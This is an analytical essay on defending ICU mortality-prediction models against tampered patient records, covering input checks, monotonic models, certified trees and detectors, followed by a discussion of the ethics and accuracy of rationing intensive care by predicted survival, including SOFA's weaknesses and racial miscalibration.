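| Model | No repair | Repaired weights | Repaired examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

Changing the weights hardly helped, probably because these models depend more on their examples when given a new task. Changing those examples made the models much harder to mislead, with little loss of precision. TabPFNv2's precision fell from 35.3% to 34.6%, or about four more false alarms per 1,000 patients, and TabICL's fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, or about 22 more. Both models still have lower robust accuracy than the adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN.

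The attacker in these tests could see the model's weights and its examples, so the improvement doesn't rely on keeping them secret. However, it varies with the attack used for the repair. When the researchers prepared TabPFNv2's examples with CAPGD, which takes less compute than CAA, its recall on the phishing data was 94.7% against CAPGD. Testing with CAPGD alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but recall against CAA was 25.9%, compared with 25.2% without any repair.

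There are at most 10,000 examples, so only a few may resemble a patient with a rare illness, and the repair may alter some of those. The published results don't break recall down by diagnosis. A hospital would also have to prepare the examples again whenever it replaced them with more recent patients.

### Refusing impossible records and questioning sudden changes

Input checks inspect each record before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. The simplest checks block records that violate the constraints on their values, such as a record whose lowest heart rate is above its highest.

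The benchmark gives an idea of how well this works because it treats an impossible record as a failed attack, as if hospital software had caught the record and staff had restored the original. TabTransformer normally predicts 75.5% of deaths. It still predicts 74.6% under an attack that ignores the constraints, but only 45.9% under one that obeys them. The check therefore stops careless tampering and many honest mistakes, but someone who knows the rules can get past it.

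A developer can make the check harder to evade through constraint augmentation, which means adding relations that every genuine record satisfies but that an attacker who doesn't know about them will probably break. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, this is the only defence designed specifically for tables, and a shortcoming of the research is that such defences have rarely been attacked. A hospital should assume that the protection will eventually fail if it depends on the attacker not knowing the added relations.

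A check that rejects impossible values can't catch a believable false one. Laboratories already have a partial remedy, the delta check, which compares a new result with the patient's previous one. Suppose the woman with pneumonia had a lactate of 4.4 two hours ago, and someone now enters 1.4 instead of 4.1. Either value is plausible on its own, but if the limit is a change of 2.0 over two hours, the software flags the drop of 3.0 for review. Someone who knows the limit can stay below it by lowering the value in two steps of 1.5 over successive results, but that takes more work and leaves two false entries for an auditor to find.

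Both kinds of check can harm the sickest patients. When a patient starts to bleed heavily, lactate may rise from 2 to 9 between samples, which looks like an error. If the software withholds its prediction until someone repeats the test, it delays the alarm for a patient who needs help urgently. I would let software block a record only if it breaks a rule of arithmetic or definition, such as a lowest value above the highest. For an extreme value or a sudden change, the software should show a prediction immediately, mark the doubtful result and prompt staff to repeat the test. It could also show the risk with and without the new value. Someone should still check on the patient when a record is blocked, because a patient with an impossible blood pressure reading may also be dying.

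### Models whose risk can only rise

A monotonic model can't lower its predicted risk when a chosen feature gets worse. If two records differ only in lactate, the one with more lactate always gets an equal or higher risk. In logistic regression, the developer forbids negative weights for features like lactate. In decision trees, the training program rejects any split that would give the worse side a lower risk, and XGBoost has a setting for this.

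WiDS stores the day's lowest and highest values of many vital signs separately, so a model can be required to raise its predicted risk as the highest heart rate goes up and as the lowest goes down. This largely avoids the usual objection to such rules, which is that many vital signs are dangerous both when too high and when too low. A model with these rules could not have repeated the failure that Pias and colleagues found, in which fever lowered the predicted risk.

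Monotonicity also makes the worst case easy to calculate without a search. If each field may change by up to a fixed amount and the model is monotonic in all of them, the risk is lowest when every field is at its healthiest allowed value. For the woman with pneumonia, suppose the limits are 3 beats per minute, 3 mmHg and 0.2 mmol/L. Her healthiest allowed record is the altered one from the first section, with a risk of 0.47, so a change within those limits can flip her prediction. If that risk were 0.51, no change within the limits could flip it.

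A monotonic model blocks only attacks in which a worse value lowers the predicted risk. An attacker can still make a patient look healthier by replacing bad results with better ones. Neither Simonetto's group nor Djilani's tested a monotonic model, so how much robust accuracy it would add on WiDS is an open question.

A monotonic constraint helps with patients whose measurements are more extreme than any in the training data. If a patient has a lactate of 25 and nobody in the training data had more than 18, the model must give her at least the risk it would give her at 18. The main drawback is worse calibration. If doctors treat very fast breathing so aggressively that those patients die less often than patients with slightly slower breathing, a monotonic model will overestimate their risk under usual care. For a warning system, overestimating risk is often better than underestimating it.

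### Trees with a guarantee

For models made of decision trees, software can sometimes prove that no change within set limits would flip a prediction. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) includes a simple version of this proof. For each tree, the program follows every branch the patient could reach with the allowed changes and finds the lowest score among them, then adds up the results from all the trees. If the total is still high enough to predict death, no allowed change can flip the prediction.

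This invented example applies a model of three trees to the same woman. The model predicts death if the trees' outputs add up to more than zero. Her lactate of 4.1 may change by 0.3, and her lowest systolic pressure of 88 may change by 3.

| Tree | Score now | Lowest score within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate above 4.0 adds 0.4, otherwise subtracts 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Lactate above 4.2 subtracts 0.3, otherwise adds 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
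| Pressure below 95 adds 0.4, otherwise subtracts 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The lowest total is below zero, so this method can't certify her prediction. But the method is too pessimistic, because it combines the −0.2, which requires a lactate of 4.0 or less, with the −0.3, which requires one above 4.2. The lowest total she could actually reach is 0.5, so her prediction is safe.

In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) work out which end points of a model's decision trees a single record could reach together. Finding the exact smallest change to a record that would alter the model's prediction can take exponentially long for a large model, so their method gives a guaranteed lower limit on that change, which improves the longer the program runs. On models trained on ten datasets, it was hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact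 approach.

A guarantee measures a model's robustness but doesn't improve it. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) changes how the trees are trained and reports substantially better robustness on a variety of datasets. Shallower trees may also help. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) found on three datasets that they tended to be more robust, even when accuracy was similar. It also found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its robustness, so a predicted risk of 0.95 may be easier to flip than one of 0.70.

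A correct guarantee holds against any change within its limits, however much the attacker knows. Constraints between fields don't weaken it, because they only rule out records the attacker might have used. But the guarantee doesn't cover false entries outside its limits, so a hospital worried about falsely recorded dialysis would have to set limits that allow that field to take either value. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) warns that certified methods often work poorly on wide tables with mixed constraints, and WiDS, with 186 features, may be such a table.

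Certification does not exclude any patients unless staff ignore predictions that lack a guarantee. Ignoring them would be a mistake, because an uncertified prediction may still be right.

### Detectors of unusual inputs

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary records look like and flags those that don't fit. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) propose training the detector only on the patients an attack affects least. They suspected that training on very irregular patients broadens the range of records the detector treats as ordinary so much that altered records fall within it.

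ROAST first attacks every patient's records and scores each moment by multiplying the squared change in the altered vital sign by a weight for that sign. It then sorts the patients into two groups by how their scores change over time, and trains the detector on the real and altered records of the lower-scoring group. In the experiments, the researchers altered only one vital sign per dataset, so the same weight applied to every patient and the score depended only on how far the attack moved the reading.

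| Dataset | Prediction | Less vulnerable patients | More vulnerable patients | Largest gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM | Blood glucose | 3 | 9 | 27.8% |
| MIMIC | Death | 889 | 12,111 | 89.8% |
| PhysioNet CinC | Sepsis | 11,299 | 29,037 | 3.13% |

Recall is the share of altered records that the detector catches. Compared with training on everyone's unaltered records, it rose on average by 16.2% against an attacker with limited knowledge of the prediction model and by 3.93% against one with full knowledge. Each training run also took 88.3% less time, not counting the initial attacks and grouping.

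The largest gain warrants some caution. In the MIMIC experiment, the attack set pacemaker rates between 150 and 200 beats per minute, but the highest rate in the data was 130. A one-line rule that flagged any rate above 130 would have caught every record altered this way.

None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, a limitation that Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a change that both misleads the model and seems ordinary. Even without that knowledge, many records altered by PGD, a standard gradient attack, went undetected. The detectors caught 62% of these records on average with ROAST, and 65% when they trained on real and altered records from all patients.

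Detectors are also the defense most likely to mistake extreme patients' genuine readings for attacks. ROAST left 93% of the MIMIC patients out of its training data. Elnawawy and colleagues checked whether this harmed the more vulnerable group and found that the detectors caught 71% of altered records in that group, up from 65%. This is reassuring about missed attacks, but the comparison doesn't cover false alarms. In the diabetes data, one detector raised more false alarms, which the researchers attribute to genuine readings from the kinds of patients left out of training.

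Most alarms would be false because tampering is rare. Suppose someone has altered 100 of 100,000 records, and a detector flags 70% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones. It would flag 70 altered records and 9,990 genuine ones. If the hospital withheld predictions for every flagged record, the detector would do far more harm than the tampering.

### An order for a hospital team

I would start with the repairs that take little effort and are easy to undo. After each one, the team should test the whole system again with an attack designed with knowledge of the repair, and repeat the deterioration test. It should also count false alarms among the sickest patients separately.

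1. **Remove inputs that are easy to exploit.** Leave out the APACHE death probabilities if the model performs nearly as well without them. Compare treatments that staff report, such as dialysis, with the machine's or pharmacy's own records.
2. **Add input checks.** Block impossible records, question sudden changes, and make sure that every blocked record reaches a person.
3. **Try shallow, monotonic trees.** Compare their AUC and calibration with those of the current model. Then set a limit for each field and count how many predictions are safe within it.
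4. **Retrain on altered records if a neural network is clearly better.** Use small limits for each field, and compare versions that flag the same share of patients. Add artificial records only if several generators have been tried and one helps at that share. For a foundation model, change the examples instead of the weights.
5. **Run a detector silently.** For some months, record which patients it would have flagged, without acting on it. If they die much more often than other patients and their records turn out to be correct, the detector is mostly finding severe illness, and the hospital shouldn't let it block anyone's prediction.

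## Whether predicted survival should decide who gets intensive care

Even if nobody could mislead a survival model, a hospital would still need a rule for using its predictions to choose between patients. Suppose one patient has a 30% risk of death and another has a 70% risk. A hospital that treats the sickest first would give its last bed to the patient at 70%, while one that favours likely survivors would give it to the patient at 30%. Both hospitals could use the same model, and making it more accurate wouldn't show which rule is right.

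Much of the argument about using predicted survival to allocate intensive care dates from the spring of 2020, when hospitals expected to run out of ventilators. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), Emanuel, Persad and colleagues name four values on which earlier proposals agreed: getting the most benefit from scarce resources, treating people equally, rewarding or promoting usefulness to others, and giving priority to the worst off. Each value supports more than one rule, and they conclude that no single value is enough.

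### The main rules and the objections to them

Emanuel and colleagues put saving the most lives first, because it is hard to ask health workers and the public to take risks and make sacrifices in a pandemic on an empty promise of saving lives. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, also defends this rule in terms of individual claims, which doesn't require adding up welfare. On this view, everyone has a claim on society to be protected from an early death, and if society can't meet every claim, it should meet as many as possible. The main objection is that the rule repeatedly disadvantages people who were already ill or disabled before the emergency, because they tend to have the worst prognosis.

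The goal of saving the most years of life gives more weight to patients who would live longer after leaving hospital. White and Lo (2020), in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds*, argue that survival to discharge is too narrow a goal. Many people would rather save someone who would lose 40 years of life than someone whose chronic illness will probably be fatal within a few. American rules for lung transplants already take survival after the operation into account. The two goals can conflict. A patient with a 50% chance of surviving and 40 years to live if they do has an expected 20 years, while one with a 90% chance and three years to live has 2.7.

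Disability rights advocates object that ranking patients by how long they are expected to live gives lower priority to people whose disabilities shorten their lives, even when treatment might work just as well for them. The University of Pittsburgh accepted this objection, and its 2021 policy leaves out quality of life and long-term life expectancy, so a patient expected to live three more years ranks equally with one expected to live 30. The policy still lowers the priority of anyone likely to die within a year from an end-stage illness. After consulting experts on disability rights, the university chose not to give examples of such illnesses, because staff might apply a list without assessing the individual. The policy also forbids taking a ventilator from someone who already used one at home.

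Some disability advocates would go further and reject survival chances as a criterion altogether. *Simulation of the mortality after different ex ante (secondary) and ex post triage methods* modeled a hospital that repeatedly reassessed its patients and gave beds to those most likely to survive. ICU mortality fell in every group, and most among disabled and chronically ill patients, but the hospital also discharged or refused these patients disproportionately often. The lower mortality is weak evidence against the advocates' position, since an ICU can lower its death rate by moving dying patients elsewhere.

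Excluding everyone with a particular diagnosis is harder to defend than ranking patients by prognosis. Some older plans barred patients with conditions such as severe heart failure, end-stage kidney disease or severe cognitive impairment. White and Lo object that these plans applied a test of long-term prognosis to only some patients. *Frailty Triage* makes the same point about British guidance, which questioned intensive care for patients at level 5 or above on a frailty scale. About half of the patients at level 5 who need intensive care survive for a year. If that chance of survival is the reason for doubt, doctors should have the same doubt about a patient who isn't frail but has the same chance. This is probably the best argument for using a survival model, because it would apply one test to everyone.

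Emergency departments normally treat the sickest patients first. This helps those in the most immediate danger, and the others can usually wait. During a shortage, this approach can fill beds with patients who die despite treatment. *The Italian document*, a set of national recommendations from the pandemic, rejects it for intensive care and gives priority to the patients most likely to survive with treatment.

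The main argument for giving younger patients priority is fairness over a lifetime. White and Lo regard them as the worst off because they have had the least chance to live through life's stages. Everyone who is old was once young, so the rule doesn't permanently favour one group, as a preference for one sex would. Critics still see it as discrimination, and European guidelines disagree about whether age should count, according to *Among equity and dignity*. White and Lo and the University of Pittsburgh both use age only to break ties, for example between a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old with similar scores.

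First come, first served is easy to apply and never takes a bed from someone who has one. Emanuel and colleagues think it suits kidneys, because patients can survive the wait, but not ventilators. It favours people who live near a hospital and penalises those who fell ill later, perhaps because they had followed public health advice. The rule looks better when a hospital can expand. *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality* (Matos, Roepke and colleagues, 2026) describes a large academic hospital in São Paulo that admitted patients in order of arrival in 2020, but had also increased its ICU beds from 94 to 300.

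If a lottery gives all eligible patients the same chance, nobody gains by altering an eligible patient's record. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. If fairness gives two people a claim to the same kidney, the weaker claim still counts even when the other is slightly stronger. The hospital can't give both people the kidney, so the closest it can come is to give each a chance of getting it. Broome therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim brings a better chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker replied that such a lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than the other. Jain and colleagues illustrate his objection with a patient who has a 1% chance of survival and might get a kidney instead of a patient with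 a 99% chance.

### Surviving with a bed and surviving because of one

Saving the most lives is not the same as treating the patients most likely to survive. Suppose two patients need the last ICU bed, and someone knows their true chances:

| | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Gain from the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Patient B | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

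If two patients need the same intensive care bed, ranking them by predicted survival can lead to more deaths. In one hypothetical case, patient A has a 90% chance of surviving with the bed and an 80% chance without it, while patient B has a 50% chance with it and a 10% chance without it. The ranking gives the bed to A, so the expected number of survivors is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If B gets the bed, it is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Across 100 such pairs, choosing A each time would lead to 30 more deaths on average.

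Treating the sickest first would correctly pick B here, but only by luck. If B's chance of survival were 5% with the bed and 1% without it, the bed would help A more, but the rule would still pick B.

An ICU survival model estimates only the chance of survival with intensive care, because it learns from people who received it. Every patient in the WiDS dataset was in intensive care, so the data contain no outcomes for patients who were refused it. Adversarial training and better calibration cannot supply those outcomes.

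Emanuel and colleagues have the right aim, which is to give priority to sick people who could recover with treatment over those who are unlikely to recover even with it and those who are likely to recover without it. The scoring systems don't measure how much treatment would improve a patient's chance of recovery. White and Lo say a low score on their scale means a higher likelihood of benefit from critical care, but the scale measures the likelihood of survival. On the University of Pittsburgh version, patient A would get one point for a 10% risk of death and patient B three points for a 50% risk. Fewer points mean higher priority, so A would get the bed.

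White and Lo have a good defence for ventilators. Patients who cannot breathe without the machine have almost no chance of surviving without it, so their gain from it nearly equals their chance of survival with it. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Simulating crisis triage*, a study that simulates ventilator rationing, where every patient who loses or never gets a ventilator dies. They also run versions in which, of the refused patients who had survived in reality, only 70% or 90% die.

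The defence fails for ICU beds in general. Most of the WiDS patients (91.4%) survived, and some of them may have done nearly as well on a ward with close monitoring. A ranking by predicted survival would give these patients the highest priority. *Triage of Critically Ill Patients* warns against admitting people who are too well to need intensive care, as well as those too sick to benefit from it.

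Some guidance, such as the *Israeli Position Paper*, tells triage teams to compare a patient's expected outcome in intensive care with the expected outcome on the ward. Doctors already attempt this comparison when they decide on an admission, as *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* explains. It cites a French study in which ICU doctors estimated mortality at the time of the decision and overestimated it for both the patients they admitted and those they didn't. If they overestimated mortality equally in intensive care and on the ward, their estimate of the benefit of intensive care could still be about right.

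Old records can't easily replace the doctors' estimates. Patients whom an ICU refused were often too well or too sick for it, so comparing their death rate with that of admitted patients mixes the effect of intensive care with the reasons for refusal. Random assignment would separate the two, but withholding a free bed for research would be indefensible. During a real shortage, a lottery used to allocate beds among similar patients would also produce this evidence. Jain and colleagues argue that, in allocation generally, decision-makers who always choose the same people can't learn how the others would have done.

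### How well SOFA predicted who would die

Hospitals needed a way to estimate prognosis in 2020, and most plans relied on SOFA, an organ failure score designed to describe illness. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies included the score. According to CHEST's *Operationalizing Crisis Standards of Care*, 58% of American state protocols used it, and more than half of the protocols in another review refused intensive care to patients who scored above 11.

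Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality*, tested SOFA on the patients for whom these plans were written. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study covered 675 people with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed a ventilator in 18 American ICUs. They calculated each score from the worst values in the 48 hours before intubation. Nearly three quarters of the patients died or went to a hospice. The AUC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.63), according to *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)*, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

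*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, a study at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, found the opposite. It reports an AUC of 0.883 for 320 patients with severe breathing trouble from COVID-19, and every patient who scored above 11 died. Only 111 of the 320 were intubated, which probably explains much of the difference. Telling patients who need only oxygen from those who need a ventilator is fairly easy and raises the AUC, but rationing requires distinctions among patients who all need a ventilator.

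The same caution applies to learned models. The AUCs of 0.87 on WiDS and 0.904 for the modern GOSSIS score come from ICU populations in which most patients were never close to death. Both would probably be lower among patients competing for a last bed.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that SOFA is weak in this role. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 hospitals in the American Midwest, 90% of them with COVID-19. They fitted their models at 12 hospitals and tested them at the other ten, with these AUCs:

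| Score | Hospitals used for fitting | Hospitals used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA in New York's three bands | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SOFA | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| SOFA and age | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The article's abstract gives 0.66 for SOFA and age at the test hospitals, but its results section and figure both give 0.62.

At the test hospitals, the average SOFA was 6.25 for patients under 40 and 5.30 for patients over 80, so a SOFA ranking would have tended to put the older group first. About 5% of the younger group died, compared with 31% of the older group. In the combined score, each decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 45-year-old with a SOFA of 8 scores about 15 (0.26 × 27 + 8) and a 75-year-old with a SOFA of 4 scores about 19, which reverses their order under SOFA alone.

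Hermsen and colleagues want triage rules to again include age, which many American states had removed after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Unlike the argument about life's stages, theirs uses age only as evidence about survival. Their score would treat an 80-year-old and a 30-year-old equally if they had the same predicted risk.

Matos and colleagues tested two complete triage scores on 992 ventilated COVID-19 patients in São Paulo, 58% of whom died. An older American score by White's group, which combines SOFA, age and chronic illness, had an AUC of 0.73. A score recommended by the Brazilian intensive care association had an AUC of 0.67, no better than age alone. Their Brier scores were 0.205 and 0.222, compared with 0.244 for predicting a 58% risk of death for everyone. Neither score was useful for deciding whom to refuse at a predicted risk above 80%, although Matos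 and colleagues argue that the main purpose of a triage score is to identify the extreme cases. The data come from one hospital, and the researchers had to assume that patients under 50 had been in good physical condition before they fell ill.

In one study, mortality among patients with a SOFA score of exactly 11 ranged from 29% to 67%, depending on the diagnosis. Refusing intensive care to everyone above a fixed score would therefore exclude some patients with a reasonable chance of survival.

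Prediction may improve once treatment has begun. *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality* reports an AUC of 0.57 for the first score and 0.77 for the average over the stay. That average includes the patient's last days, so clinicians could not have used it on day three. Still, the result fits White and Lo's advice to offer ventilation as a time-limited trial and then reassess. They warn that a trial that is too short will take ventilators from patients who would have survived with a few more days of ventilation.

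There is much less evidence on learned models for rationing. *Combined Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation for Healthcare Process Optimization*, a 2025 review, describes one 2021 project that combined a learned COVID-19 prognosis with a simulated hospital to find the threshold that minimised deaths at different levels of demand. The newest platform, by Walsh and colleagues, replays the records of 2,365 intubated patients in a New York health system that owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic. It compares eight strategies, including a lottery and first come, first served, but those that rank patients by prognosis use point scores rather than learned models. The results will appear in a separate publication.

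### When two scores are too close to rank

A triage rule has to turn a score into an order, and small differences can then decide who gets the bed. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* lists the SOFA bands in three state plans. Leaving aside age and other illnesses, the plans treat neighbouring scores like this:

| SOFA scores of two patients | New York, 2015 | Maryland, 2021 | Colorado, 2020 |
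|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 7 goes first | Equal | Equal |
| 8 and 9 | Equal | 8 goes first | Equal |
| 9 and 10 | Equal | Equal | 9 goes first |

Each plan has a cutoff where a one-point difference changes a patient's priority, although the same difference would not matter under the other two plans. A tiny change in a measurement can add that point. A creatinine of 1.9 mg/dl adds one point to SOFA and a creatinine of 2.0 adds two, so a difference too small for the laboratory to measure reliably could move a patient from New York's first tier to its second.

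Missing values can have a larger effect. Hermsen and colleagues gave zero points for any part of SOFA that had not been measured. Walsh and colleagues did the same, and note that this is what happens in practice. This means that a patient whose liver function has not been tested is scored as having a healthy liver. If patients who are more likely to survive go first, a doctor could move a patient up the queue by not ordering a bilirubin test, without entering any false data.

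For a model with continuous risks, the noise test from the section on measurement error shows when two patients' risks are too close to rank reliably. In that test, realistic noise gave the *z* of the woman with pneumonia a standard deviation of 0.22. If two patients each have independent noise of that size, the difference between their values of *z* has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.22, or 0.31. The table shows how often the recorded risks would put the two in the wrong order.

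| True risks of death | Difference in *z* | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 0.08 | 40% |
| 47% and 53% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 45% and 55% | 0.40 | 10% |
| 40% and 60% | 0.81 | under 1% |

Jain and colleagues use patients with survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49 to argue for a lottery. Measurement error strengthens their case. Suppose that 1,000 such pairs each compete for one ventilator, that everyone refused dies, and that recorded risk ranks the wrong patient first in 40% of pairs. Ranking by true survival chance would save 510 people on average, ranking by recorded risk 502, and a coin toss 500. By using recorded risk, the hospital would save two more people than with a coin toss, but it would wrongly tell 40% of the patients it refused that they had the worse prognosis.

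Someone who cares only about the number of survivors can correctly reply that two lives still matter, so noise alone doesn't make a ranking worthless. But the calculation assumes that measurement noise is the model's only error. The order could also change if the model were retrained on a different sample of patients, or if an error affected one kind of patient more than another. When the scores are this close, a small bias of that sort can easily outweigh the small advantage of ranking.

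Deliberate changes to the input data are worse than noise because the person who makes them chooses who benefits. In a strict ranking, any reduction in a patient's predicted risk may move her ahead of another patient, even if her risk doesn't cross a threshold.

### Broad bands, lotteries and doctors' judgement

Small differences in predicted risk affect a patient's priority less often when a policy uses broad bands. The University of Pittsburgh policy gives one to four points for the predicted risk of death in hospital, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. It adds four points if the patient will probably die within a year anyway, and subtracts one for frontline essential workers and one for people from very disadvantaged neighbourhoods. A hospital can use the total directly or sort patients into three groups, with totals of 1–3, 4–5 and 6–8. The policy recommends the groups to hospitals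 that don't want small differences in a little-tested score to decide who gets intensive care.

In the first section, small changes to the record of the woman with pneumonia lowered her predicted risk from 0.53 to 0.47. If none of the other adjustments apply to her, her total falls from three points to two, which could get her a bed if the hospital uses totals. If it uses the three groups, her priority stays the same because both totals fall in the highest-priority group. A patient like her would change groups only if her predicted risk crossed 75%.

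Groups this wide give the same priority to patients with predicted risks of 5% and 74%. Grouping also discards information, which is why New York's version of SOFA had a lower AUC than the raw score in the study by Hermsen and colleagues. The groups still have boundaries, and someone who can alter records will concentrate on patients who narrowly miss a higher-priority group.

A lottery around the cut-off avoids fixed bands. Suppose a hospital has ten beds and 30 patients. In one version that Jain and colleagues tested, the five patients with the strongest claims get beds, and the next ten enter a weighted lottery for the remaining five. This answers Hooker's objection in most cases, because it guarantees beds to patients with very strong claims and excludes those with very weak ones. But the 15th and 16th patients may differ by less than measurement error, and only the 15th enters the lottery.

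Another of their methods lowers the chances gradually by retraining the model many times on different samples of past cases. Anyone whom every version places in the top group gets the resource, and everyone else gets a chance proportional to the share of versions that place them there. A hospital could add copies of each record with realistic measurement noise, so that the chances would reflect uncertainty from both the choice of past cases and the measurements.

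They tested this on Swiss unemployment data, where the task was to give support to people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. With one type of model, a strict ranking gave 643 of every 1,000 places to such people. The tapered lottery gave them 641, even though it allotted almost a third of the places by chance. A lottery near the cut-off that randomised the same share gave them 637. Both lotteries did almost as well as the strict ranking partly because the predictions weren't very good. SOFA's predictions for ventilated patients were poor too, so a lottery would do only slightly worse than a strict ranking there, but the difference would be additional deaths.

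A lottery among everyone, weighted by survival chance, would lose far more lives. Suppose two patients have survival chances of *p* and 1 − *p*, with *p* the larger, and the one not chosen dies. The lottery then saves (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) fewer lives per pair than always choosing the likelier survivor. That is about one life per 100 pairs at 51% against 49%, and also at 99% against 1%, where the weaker patient almost never wins. At 75% against 25%, it is 12 or 13. A hospital therefore has the strongest reason to rank patients instead of drawing lots when the gap between their chances is moderate.

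The simplest version may be the one that Emanuel and colleagues recommended in 2020, which is to choose at random among patients with roughly similar prognoses when time and information are short, rather than draw finer distinctions between them. For a model, "roughly similar" can be defined precisely, for example as any pair of patients whose order would reverse in more than 10% of repeat measurements. In the table above, patients at 47% and 53% meet that definition, and those at 45% and 55% are right at the limit. Before drawing lots, the hospital should still check whether the patients would benefit equally from the bed, since those with equal predicted risks may benefit by very different amounts.

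The evidence doesn't clearly show that models predict survival more accurately than doctors. *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* cites earlier research in which doctors predicted survival better than scoring systems did, mostly for patients already in intensive care. Matos and colleagues also cite work in which trained doctors did better than scores, but they caution that subjective judgements may be biased. Defenders of the models can point out that doctors' judgement also varies, for example when they are tired at night.

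Jain and colleagues reject the idea that inconsistency between doctors can serve as a lottery, because human errors don't fall evenly on everyone and tend to concentrate bad outcomes on people who are already marginalised. Measurement noise has a similar defect, since patients with fewer tests or older equipment get more of it, and neither they nor their families know that the decision depends on chance.

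A fair comparison would test doctors the same way as the model. A hospital could ask them which of two past patients should get intensive care, repeat some of the pairs weeks later with realistic noise added to the measurements, and count how often they reverse their choice. If they reverse it as often as the model does, the model's fragility is no reason to prefer their judgement, and a lottery should decide close cases whether doctors or the model rank the patients.

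## Unequal errors and predictions that make themselves true

A lottery among patients with similar scores is fair only if the score is wrong by about the same amount for everyone. If the score overstates the risk for one group, members of that group lose beds to patients who are no more likely to survive. The model's overall accuracy can still look good because the largest group dominates the average. It can also look good because doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, and the deaths this causes are counted as correct predictions.

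### Scores that overstate the risk for Black patients

*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) compared predicted and observed deaths among 166,751 American ICU patients. It tested APACHE IVa, a later version of APACHE, on one database and OASIS, a simpler score with ten inputs, on another. The table shows how many patients died for each predicted death.

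| Group | APACHE IVa | OASIS | AUC of APACHE IVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Hispanic | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| White | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Asian | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Both scores predicted too many deaths in every group, but the excess was largest for Black and Hispanic patients. The AUCs do not show this because they measure only how well the scores rank patients by risk.

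Suppose a Black patient and a White patient both have a true risk of 18%, and the APACHE ratios hold at every level of risk. The score would predict a risk of 27% for the Black patient (18 / 0.67) and 24% for the White patient (18 / 0.76). Under the University of Pittsburgh policy, which adds a point above 25%, the Black patient would get two points and the White patient one, so the White patient would go first if the hospital ranked patients by total points. In a hospital that treated the sickest first, the same error would favour the Black patient.

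Two large studies found the same problem in SOFA, the score used in most American rationing plans. *Equitably allocating resources during crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) covered 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated mortality for Black patients and underestimated it for White patients. LAPS2, a score based on laboratory results, did the same despite its higher AUC (0.76 against 0.68). In a simulation, SOFA wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority group. These patients made up about 81% of the Black patients in the lower groups, according to *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a Penn LDI summary by one of the researchers.

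Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, analyzed 111,885 ICU stays at 118 hospitals. Black and White patients both had a median SOFA score of 4. Under a Pennsylvania plan that gives top priority to scores below 6, 2.7% of the Black patients and 3.8% of the White patients in the top group died. To estimate how many Black patients the plan would wrongly turn away, the researchers raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalize mortality among eligible Black and White patients. In a severe shortage, this change would have moved 2,601 Black patients' stays (15.6%) into the top group.

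That figure is probably too high, because it comes from equalising the average risk across the whole top group rather than the risk at the cut-off. The extra patients would have SOFA scores of 6 or 7. Among Black patients with scores from 6 to 8, 10.9% died, which may well be higher than the death rate among White patients who just qualify with a score of 5. There is much stronger evidence for the direction of the error than for the number of people it would affect.

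Creatinine seems to explain part of the difference in SOFA's calibration between Black and White patients. It tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function, and SOFA adds points for high creatinine. Ashana and colleagues found that removing it from the score reduced the difference. But Miller and colleagues also found a small error in the opposite direction in the platelet component, and the overall difference remained after they adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that some patients' measurements were abnormal before they fell ill, so the same score reflects a smaller acute change in those patients.

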